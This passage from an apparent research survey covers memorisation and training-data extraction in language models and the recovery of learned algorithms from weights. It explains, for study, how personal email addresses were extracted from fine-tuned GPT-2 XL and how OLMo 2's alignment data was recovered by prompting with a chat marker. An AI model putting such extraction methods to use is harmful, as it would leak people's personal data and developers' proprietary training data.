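Averaging thus preserved what the models shared and weakened what was specific to one. Models merged at the end of pretraining share nearly all their training, so much of their memorised text should survive, while their individual errors may partly cancel out. This would fit the OLMo 2 result, but Zaman and colleagues measured likelihood in small fine-tuned models, and their experiment does not show that a merged model can reproduce more text than the best of the models merged into it.

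Merging can also remove memorised text almost completely. Pandey, in *Cheap Forgetting*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a corpus containing 100 canaries, each an artificial 16-digit number, and then moved its weights part of the way back towards the original model. The fine-tuned model reproduced 97% of the canaries. A model halfway between the two reproduced none, and its loss on held-out text had returned to that of the original model. At about the same held-out loss, stopping fine-tuning early left 71% of the canaries extractable, whereas merging left 7%.

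The original Llama was never trained on the canaries, so only one of the two models held this information. A developer can therefore expect averaging to weaken memorisation of text that only one ingredient model was trained on, but not of text that all of them were trained on. In both cases, neither the merged model's loss nor tests on the ingredient models can replace an extraction test on the merged model.

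Fainter traces of training also survive merging. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues for whether one model derives from another. The test measures the correlation between the order in which the first model saw its training examples and the likelihood the second model assigns to them. It still works after fine-tuning or weight averaging. Because the correlation covers many examples, it can persist even if none of them can be extracted individually.

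### Continued training and ordinary use

Extraction tests usually prompt a model with its own training text, which ordinary users seldom do. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) therefore distinguish a model's capability to reproduce training text from its propensity to do so when the prompt contains no such text.

The researchers tested three base models, which have had no instruction training. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on a further 30 billion tokens, two-thirds from the Danish corpus Dynaword and one-third from Common Pile. The third model was Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters. The researchers generated 10,000 outputs in each setting and searched the full training corpus for matches. The table gives the share of outputs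 that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from anywhere in the corpus, excluding repetitive loops.

| Model and corpus searched | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Sentence similar to the training data | First 50 tokens of a training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
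| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| Olmo 3, its pretraining data | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Natural sentences rarely led to long matches, but having no prompt at all often produced more of them than prompting with training text. Barmina and colleagues express the comparison as a propensity score:

$$\text{PM} = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

Here $f_p$ is the rate without training text in the prompt and $f_c$ is the rate with it, so the score is 0.5 when the two rates are equal. For Olmo 3, the score is 0.08 with everyday sentences and 0.82 with no prompt. Because the score is relative, two models with the same score may reproduce very different amounts of text.

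Most of the long matches that appeared without a prompt were licences, computer code and other standard text with many copies, but duplication does not explain all of them. Comma produced matches whose first 50 tokens occurred only once in the corpus in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt and 5.1% of those prompted with training text.

The match also often came from a different document than the prompt. When prompted with the start of a training document, the models produced its true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, so a standard test of discoverable extraction would have counted most of the long matches in the last column as failures.

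DFM Decoder's training had three stages, and the researchers tested a checkpoint from the end of each. They measured the longest match in each output, and also near-verbatim recall, the share of a matched document's words that the output reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. These are the averages for prompts taken from training documents:

| Corpus and measure | Comma, before further training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Final model |
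|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile, longest match | 32.5 tokens | 29.8 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Common Pile, near-verbatim recall | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Dynaword, longest match | Not tested | 22.8 tokens | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| Dynaword, near-verbatim recall | Not tested | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.046 |

Memorisation of the new Danish corpus grew at each stage. Reproduction of the old corpus fell slightly during the first stage and then stayed about the same. Keeping some of the old data in the mixture may have limited the forgetting, but the mixture can't have included most individual passages, because its 10 billion tokens from Common Pile are only about 2% of that corpus. It would, however, have included many more copies of common licences and templates. The further training was also short, at 1.5% of Comma's original run, whereas the text inserted in the first quarter of Hubble's training faded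 during the remaining three quarters.

Long matches with Common Pile in unprompted output fell much further, from 17.7% to 1.9%, mainly because the model now wrote Danish by default. A single English word in the prompt raised the rate to 6.5%, and prompts from training documents gave 11.4%. Testing only unprompted output would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

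Barmina and colleagues did not sample real users' requests, and they warn against applying their results to instruction-tuned models. The figures for everyday sentences are therefore only a rough guide to what users of a commercial chatbot might see.

### Fine-tuning on personal data

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, followed individual email addresses through fine-tuning. They took addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron, inserted them into Wikipedia text so that each appeared exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training and gave it 25,000 prompts, each made of ten tokens of ordinary web text. An address counted as extracted if it appeared in any output. The researchers sorted the results into four categories:

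| Category | Just after the model saw the address | At a later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Extractable | Any result |
| Retained | Extractable | Still extractable |
| Forgotten | Extractable | No longer extractable |
| Assisted | Not extractable | Extractable |

Immediate memorisation was most common near the start of fine-tuning. Later, assisted memorisation made more addresses extractable than immediate memorisation did, and the model kept forgetting some addresses and recovering others. An extraction test may therefore fail to recover an address after one round of fine-tuning but recover it after the next, even if the new data do not contain it. The researchers found similar patterns in newer models and in a corpus of legal text.

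Borkar and colleagues tested whether these addresses would have become extractable anyway by going back to the point where the model had seen an address and continuing training on different text. They repeated this seven times for each of four addresses. On average, the address became extractable in only 36% of the runs, so the choice of later text mattered.

Overlapping names play an important part in assisted memorisation. For example, training on text about one person called John can make another John's address extractable. The researchers identified 177 cases of assisted memorisation and repeated the relevant stretch of training without any text that contained the names in those addresses. Afterwards, 167 of the addresses (94%) were no longer extractable. Some of these might have dropped out after any change to the text, since different text failed to make the address extractable almost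 two-thirds of the time in the earlier test, but 94% is well above that rate. A simple statistical model based on overlapping text and the frequency of surnames and domains could also distinguish the assisted addresses from others with the same first name.

An email address that combines a common first name, a common surname and a familiar domain is also fairly easy to guess. Testing whether the model produces similar addresses left out of the training data would show how many of these extractions were lucky guesses. Cooper and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. A correctly guessed address may be just as unwelcome to its owner as a memorised one.

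### What happens to other people's data

Fine-tuning a model on more people's data can make other people's data easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses and each later one on the previous model's addresses plus another 10%. With top-40 sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. They also extracted up to about 7.5 times as many of the original addresses from the final model as from a model trained on fewer. One likely reason is that a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often.

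Removing data can also expose other memorised examples. The researchers extracted addresses by greedy decoding, deleted them from the training data, fine-tuned the original model again on what was left, and repeated the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. It took four rounds before the prompts revealed no more addresses. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether variation between training runs explained this, they retrained five models without deleting anything. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions.

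The newly exposed addresses were already unusually likely under the first model. Suppose that after a prompt the model gives one address a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3. Greedy decoding outputs only the first address. If the developer deletes the data of the person it belongs to and retrains, the second address may become the most likely continuation. But it was already at risk, because anyone sampling from the first model would have seen it in about three of every ten outputs.

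Honouring one person's request for deletion can thus make another person's address easier to extract, even when the developer retrains without the deleted data. The developer would need to test the new model for everyone's data, and preferably with sampling as well as greedy decoding. (Methods that try to remove data without full retraining belong to the later section on protecting personal data.)

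### Recovering the post-training data

Instruction and alignment training can make a model reproduce less of its pretraining text without erasing that text from the weights. The instruction and alignment data can also be extracted.

Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's, and developers usually introduce these markers only after pretraining. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a question and an answer. They repeated this a million times and compared the outputs with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning.

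They first measured string similarity on a sample of 100,000 outputs:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } A \text{ into } B}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

String matching with the usual threshold of 0.9 found almost no memorised data. Comparing texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, gave far more matches, even with a threshold of 0.95. By a conservative estimate, string matching missed at least nine-tenths of the extractable data.

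One output is a multiple-choice question about the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$, with five possible answers. A training example has the same question, correct answer and explanation, but different wrong options. In both explanations, the exponents are printed as ordinary digits, so $6^4$ reads "64". The pair scores 0.699 for string similarity and 0.986 for similarity of meaning. The shared formatting error is good evidence that the model learned from this example or a close copy, but string matching would reject the pair.

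Matching by meaning also finds more matches because it is less strict. A new problem of a familiar type can score highly without being a copy of any one example. Even when the model was prompted with only a general start-of-document marker, its outputs had an average best score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 when the chat marker was added. The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold by looking at examples. Scoring outputs against similar questions the model had never seen would better show how often they reach 0.95 by chance. The measure is also unsuitable for personal data such as telephone numbers, because a number with one wrong digit may score almost perfectly and still be useless.

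For a competitor who wants to copy a model's abilities, however, a close paraphrase of a training example may be as useful as the original. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples. The resulting model matched or beat one trained on the real data in most of their benchmarks, but it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with 66% for the other model, and did somewhat worse on a set of harder mathematics problems.

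The method also recovered data used in reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct answers, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The model also became more likely to generate many of the questions during this training, with the probability rising in some cases from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. This is surprising because the training rewards the model's answers and does not directly teach it to write the questions. Barbero and colleagues do not know the cause. Similar questions outside the training set may also have become more likely, in which case part of the rise would reflect a general shift towards mathematics problems.

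The attack requires control over the chat markers, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Commercial services normally add the markers themselves, so someone with only query access would first have to find a way to imitate them.

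## Recovering a learned algorithm from the weights

Researchers have recovered complete algorithms, first by hand and more recently with automatic tools, from small networks trained on a single task. It is often easier to find an algorithm that gives the same answers as a network than to show that the network uses it.

### Addition as rotation

The most complete example of an algorithm recovered by hand is in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The network had one layer, made up of attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position.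 It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and got almost all the others right, but only long after it had fitted the training pairs.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotating around a circle, much as a clock hand moves:

1. The first weights turn the number $a$ into a point on a circle at angle $wa$, stored as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and do the same for $b$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency.
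2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into one at angle $w(a+b)$, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. The last weights give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder.
4. The network does this at several frequencies, adds up the scores and outputs the answer with the highest total.

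The arithmetic is easier to follow modulo 5. With $k = 1$, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before. To add 3 and 4, the network would combine angles of 216° and 288° to get 504°. This is the same direction as 144°, the angle for 2. The remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn changes nothing. The scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
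| $\cos(w(3+4-c))$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 with a single frequency, and the closest wrong answers would score 0.9985. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the answers one above and one below it would score −1.97.

### The evidence for rotation

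Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength in the first weights, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The weights leading from the MLP to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The MLP's activations along these directions closely matched the sines and cosines of $w(a+b)$ that the algorithm requires. A weighted sum of the five cosines $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variance in the output scores.

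They then used ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what depends on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not raise it at all. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, whereas it should have raised the loss if the description had left out something the network needed. When they instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 expected from giving every answer equal probability.

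The description of the MLP's individual units is less complete. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency, and the other 79 fitted less well. Replacing the 433 units' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Ablating the output scores also can't show how the earlier steps work, because any procedure that produced the same scores would give the same result.

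### Do all networks learn the same algorithm?

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can add in a different way. They called the method above the Clock and their alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network adds the two points themselves, not their angles:

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb) = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

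The result lies along the line at half the angle of $a+b$, so later parts of the network can double the angle to find the answer. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Modulo 5, with $k = 1$, this distance is 1.62 for 3 and 4 but only 0.62 for 1 and 4. A Pizza network's signal should therefore be weaker for some pairs than for others, whereas a Clock network's should be equally strong for all pairs. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply between the two methods as the researchers varied width and attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

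In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there are two algorithms. They studied hundreds of networks trained to add modulo 59, as well as trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock networks, the inputs to the MLP formed the same disc shape as in the Pizza networks, and activity depended in the same way on the distance between $a$ and $b$. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but that ordinary training does not produce it.

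*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks at a more abstract level, comparing them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. According to the paper, each frequency favours a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the correct answer stands out because it is in the set for every frequency. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

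Both sides agree that these networks use waves at a handful of frequencies, but they disagree about how the network combines $a$ and $b$ in its first steps. The disagreement matters for predicting which pairs the network is most likely to get wrong after a small change to its weights, but not for predicting the unmodified network's answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked how far a description of one network applies to another. They trained networks on several mathematical operations, including combining reorderings of five objects. They found the same general method throughout, but the components each network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied with the random starting weights. Interpreting one network can suggest what to look for in the next, but researchers still have to test each network separately.

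The researcher also has to look for the right kind of pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to multiplication, where earlier researchers reported that networks used all frequencies, with no clear structure. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, $3 = 2^3$ and $4 = 2^2$, so $3 \times 4 = 2^5 = 2$. A method that adds by rotation can therefore multiply if it places numbers around the circle in order of their exponents. Someone looking for waves with the numbers in their ordinary order could miss the pattern.

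### Translating a transformer into a program

Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automated much of the process for other tasks. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Its "select" operation scores how relevant each position in the input is to the current one, and "aggregate" uses those scores to average information from the positions. Other operations transform the information at a single position, as an MLP does, or turn it into scores for the next token.

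The method has three steps:

1. **Exact translation.** Every route that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable in a program. This works because the contributions from different routes simply add up. The main obstacle is layer normalisation, which rescales activations by an amount that depends on the input. The translation is exact only if a fixed scaling can replace it without changing the model's behaviour.
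2. **Causal pruning.** A search switches off parts of the program and keeps them off if the model's predictions barely change.
3. **Replacement by readable primitives.** The method tries to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "find a matching token" or "look one position back". Where nothing in the library fits, the researchers inspect the inputs and outputs of that step themselves.

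Pruning is essential because the exact translation is enormous. With four attention heads per layer, Huang and colleagues' construction gives 11 variables after one layer, 56 after two and 1,406 after four, and in each head every variable can interact with every other. Their four-layer model for finding the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which measure how often each character occurs and output the most common one. For a one-layer model of the same task, pruning reduced 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

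Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program and the model agreed on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs. For tasks with several output tokens, the two had to make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. Among the programs that passed, they chose the shortest.

The models were trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The tasks included algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules.

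| Result | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Models generalised to longer inputs | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, successfully decompiled | 8 | 9 |
| Models did not generalise to longer inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, successfully decompiled | 0 | 0 |

Some of the programs are easy to follow. To copy a string with no repeated symbols, the program first records at each position the symbol just before it. If the string is "c a t" and the model has just written "c", the program finds the position that has "c" recorded as its previous symbol and outputs the symbol there, "a". For strings of brackets nested up to four deep, the program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the string only if the numbers are equal. For sorting, the program finds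 the smallest number larger than the one it has just written.

These results support an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. But a failed decompilation does not show that a model has no simple algorithm. The method failed for five of the formal languages on which models generalised. For instance, it worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but failed for brackets nested up to 3 deep because a fixed scaling could not replace layer normalisation in that model.

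The failures on models that did not generalise also depend partly on the test. Huang and colleagues required each program to match its model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, three times the training length. When they required a match only at training lengths, they could decompile some of these models, although the programs might not match the models on longer inputs. They still could not decompile others, which suggests that the internal procedures of those models are more tangled.

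### Building a network that is easy to read

An alternative is to design the network so that its algorithm is easier to extract. In an ordinary transformer, many features overlap in the same set of activations. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which stores each intermediate result as a single number. Its attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and its small MLPs normally take two numbers as input. Early in training, each component reads a mixture of the available numbers, and training gradually restricts it to particular ones.

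The researchers then extract the program piece by piece. For each attention head, they test whether it copies from a fixed distance back, or picks the largest or smallest of several recent values. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches its inputs and outputs. Starting from the network's output, they work backwards and replace each component with its formula. A network trained to tell whether two binary digits differ gave, after simplification, the formula

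$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

This is 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The extracted code was 100% accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. It scored 98% and 99% on two others, 67% on a division task and 2% on a physics task called "magnetic". The researchers had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. They also showed that a network's design influences which algorithm it learns. A network with MLPs found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, while one without MLPs learned an attention head that copied the larger number directly. The code therefore describes that particular network, and an ordinary transformer may solve the same task in another way.

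### Certifying extracted blocks

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies a different method to existing language models with up to 3 billion parameters. It divides a transformer into its layers, or blocks, and makes a separate, explicit implementation of each. A certificate records how closely each implementation matches the original block on a set of prompts, and includes digital fingerprints of the files. Anyone with the files can repeat the calculation to check the figures.

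Andric also proved a theorem, checked by computer, about how errors combine when all the extracted blocks run together. If block $i$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on any input, and block $j$ can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of $K_j$, the final error for a model with $n$ blocks is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} K_j$$

With two blocks, for example, an error of 0.01 in the first could grow to 0.03 if the second block can triple it. If the second block adds an error of 0.02 of its own, the total is at most 0.05.

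For real language models, this limit is too loose to be useful. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 22 blocks. For the five that Andric examined most closely, the magnification limits ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If every block after the first had the lowest of these limits, an error of 0.002 in the first block would give a bound of more than $10^{100}$, whereas the largest deviation Andric observed was about 2.13. The theorem also requires error limits that hold for every possible input, but Andric measured the errors on only a few prompts, including a "stress" set of ten with 251 tokens in total.

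BlockCert did not simplify anything in these experiments. Andric copied the original weights into the new implementations, so the errors came only from small numerical differences between two ways of running the same calculation. A certificate shows the accuracy of the copy, which is as hard to understand as the original.

| Method | Models tested | What it produces | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
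| Decompilation to RASP | Small ordinary transformers trained on one task | A short program, in successful cases | At least 90% agreement with the model |
| Discrete Transformer | Specially designed networks trained on one task | Python code | Accuracy of the code on test data |
| BlockCert | Existing language models | A copy of each block, with a certificate | Numerical error on chosen prompts |

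### How a wrong program can pass

A program can agree with a network on most or all sampled inputs and still miss a systematic error. Suppose a network adds correctly modulo 113 except when the first number is 77. A program that always adds correctly will agree with the network on 99.1% of pairs, far above the 90% criterion, even though it leaves out the network's most unusual behaviour. A test on 100 random pairs has a 41% chance of finding no disagreement. Researchers could test all 12,769 pairs here, but they could not test every input if the inputs were strings of 150 symbols.

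The choice of inputs matters as well as their number. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that plays the computer game Breakout, with weights written by the language model Claude Opus 5.5. An extracted program matched the network in every game state the researchers tested, but no exact translation into simple rules was possible for boards that could never arise in play. The program describes well how the network plays, but it may not predict the network's output on an impossible board.

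Even perfect agreement cannot identify the algorithm, but swapping activations between sums, as in the earlier carry example, can rule out some alternatives. The rotation method gives precise predictions for such swaps. Suppose the network is adding 50 and 60, and a researcher replaces the part of its activations that represents frequency 42 with the corresponding part from 10 + 20. If all five frequencies are weighted equally, the score for 110 should fall from 5 to 3.90, and the score for 30 should rise from 2.31 to 3.41. There would be no reason to expect these changes in a network that looked up its answers in a table.

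Huang and colleagues' pruning is also a kind of intervention, because it removes parts of the model and tests whether the predictions stay the same. This shows that the remaining parts are enough to produce the behaviour. But the method also adjusts the layer normalisation and refits some of the MLPs to reproduce the model's outputs. Some of the agreement may come from this fitting, so a program that matches the model does not necessarily follow the same steps. A stricter test would be to swap intermediate values between runs of the model and check whether the same swaps in the program have the same effects.

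Ablation can also fail to rule out a rival explanation. Chughtai and colleagues described how a network combines reorderings. Their description explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not change the loss. But according to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that those networks used a different algorithm.

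An extraction method can be tested on a network whose algorithm is already known. Goworek and colleagues used a Breakout-playing network that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had written weight by weight, without training. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately translated its weights into Python. Both models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights, which was to work out where the ball would land and move the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

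### Why this does not yet work for large language models

The Breakout network was unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units acted like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way on three games, two of their own design, and asked Astra to work out each game from the weights. It recovered the layout of the board every time, which a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights also shows, but it mostly missed the rules. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player had to hit them. Astra had no tools in this test, so the comparison with the Breakout network exaggerates the effect of ordinary training.

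Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe an entire large language model, because the training data includes so much varied grammar and factual knowledge. The exact translation of even the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, would have nearly 50 trillion variables. The pruning method avoids writing out the full program, but Huang and colleagues have not shown that it works on a model of this size. Their method also assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most modern language models don't use. Layer normalisation may be less of a problem, since other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work without it and performance dropped only slightly.

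Looking for small programs inside a language model may be more realistic. Real language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, much like the extracted program for copying strings. But an investigator who finds such a program still has to work out when the model uses it and what else affects the output. Every input to the addition network is a sum and researchers can test every pair, whereas a language model's prompt may contain the same arithmetic in a table, a story or a piece of code. A program recovered from one kind of prompt may not describe what the model does with another.

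## When a learned algorithm becomes recoverable during training

A network can hold a working algorithm in its weights well before the algorithm is detectable from its answers. The clearest case is the small network that adds modulo 113, where the algorithm forms over thousands of training steps while the network still gets most unseen sums wrong. In language models, parts of some algorithms appear within the first 1% of training, but the components that carry them out can change later.

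### Grokking

In most training runs, accuracy on unseen examples rises with accuracy on the training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an extreme exception in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of the table for a mathematical operation and tested them on the rest. When they used half the table for division modulo 97, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to do equally well on the other half. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

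The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose more or less together when the training set was a larger share of the table, but the delay grew fast as that share shrank. For a table showing how reorderings of five objects combine, cutting the share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50% when the share was between 25% and 30%.

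### Seeing the algorithm before the answers improve

Nanda and colleagues used the addition network to find out what happens during the delay. They trained it with strong weight decay for 40,000 epochs, each a single update computed from all the training pairs.

The finished network adds by rotating around a circle at five key frequencies. Its output scores for a pair of numbers therefore split into two parts:

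$$z(a,b) = z_{\text{key}}(a,b) + z_{\text{rest}}(a,b)$$

The first part, $z_{\text{key}}$, contains the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, and the second, $z_{\text{rest}}$, contains everything else. The restricted loss is computed from only $z_{\text{key}}$ and a constant. It is low if rotation is enough to give the right answers. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs from $z_{\text{rest}}$ alone. It is low if the network can still produce the right answers for those pairs without rotation. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five frequencies should do little damage to them.

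Nanda and colleagues computed both losses throughout training and found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network fits its training pairs without using the five frequencies. In the second, it comes to rely on rotation even for sums it had already memorised, although its training and test losses hardly change. The test loss drops only in the third phase, after the network has learned the rotation method. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later phases to weight decay. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so shrinking all the weights favours rotation.

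A made-up example shows why the answers improve so late. Suppose that, for every sum, rotation scores the right answer 4 points above each wrong one. The memorised part adds 6 points to the right answer for each training pair, but adds 6 points to a wrong answer for an unseen pair. The network then gets the training pair right by 10 points and the unseen pair wrong by 2. If it used only the key frequencies, it would get both right. Once weight decay has cut the memorised part from 6 points to 3, the network gets the unseen pair right by 1 point. Accuracy can therefore jump even though both parts change gradually.

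Someone who has only an early checkpoint can't compute these losses directly, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, and the frequencies a network uses depend on its random starting weights. An outsider who suspected rotation could remove each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn to see which ones mattered, but Nanda and colleagues did not test how early this would work. They also tracked how far the weights were concentrated in a few frequencies. This can be measured without knowing which frequencies the network will use, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. They also could not predict when a network would start to generalise.

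### What an outsider could recover at each phase

The network trained on about 3,831 of the 12,769 possible pairs. An outsider who can query it can ask for every sum and check the answers. During memorisation and circuit formation, a wrong answer shows that a pair was not in the training set, and a right answer suggests that it was. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 8,938 held-out pairs the network gets right:

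| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Held-out pairs answered correctly | Training pairs as a share of all right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (1 in 113) | 79 | 98% |
| 10% | 894 | 81% |
| 50% | 4,469 | 46% |
| 100% | 8,938 | 30% |

Before the network generalises, an outsider can identify the training set almost perfectly by checking which pairs the network answers correctly. Once it generalises, it answers every pair correctly, and the outsider can tell only that 30% of all pairs were in the training set.

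The first row assumes that memorising one sum does not help with any other. Power and colleagues point out that a transformer can easily learn to ignore the order of two numbers. If it did so while memorising, it would also correctly answer the held-out pairs whose reverse is in the training set, about 30% of them, and the share in the last column would fall to about 58%.

Accuracy is a crude measure, so equal accuracy on training and held-out pairs does not prove that the network has forgotten its training pairs. The finished network's average loss on held-out pairs was about 0.00000024, so it gave the right answers a probability of almost exactly 1. Someone with the weights could still check whether the loss on training pairs was consistently lower. Nanda and colleagues plotted the average training and test loss but did not try to tell individual training pairs from held-out ones. Excluded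 loss might be a more sensitive test, because removing the rotation would expose any remaining memorised answers. They calculated it only for training pairs. If it were lower for those than for held-out pairs, the network would still hold information about its training set.

Someone with the weights could recover most from a checkpoint late in circuit formation. At epoch 9,000, say, the right answers still reveal the training set, and the rotation method is largely in place. Someone who could only send queries to the same checkpoint would see a network that appeared to have memorised its training sums and learned nothing else. (Whether grokked networks are easier to make forget particular examples is a question for the section on protecting personal data.)

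### Moving the algorithm into a new network

A later study, *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026), suggests that different layers acquire their parts of the algorithm at different times. It introduces a method for dividing a network's predictions into contributions from each training step, training example and weight, and applies it to a transformer that also adds modulo 113 but learns much faster. The transformer answered almost all its training pairs correctly by about step 800 and every test pair by step 1,939.

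The last layer contributed most while the network memorised. The middle layers then learned to represent sums as positions in a cycle. In the final cleanup phase, most of the change came from the first and last layers, which lost memorised answers and also adjusted to use the algorithm the middle layers were already computing.

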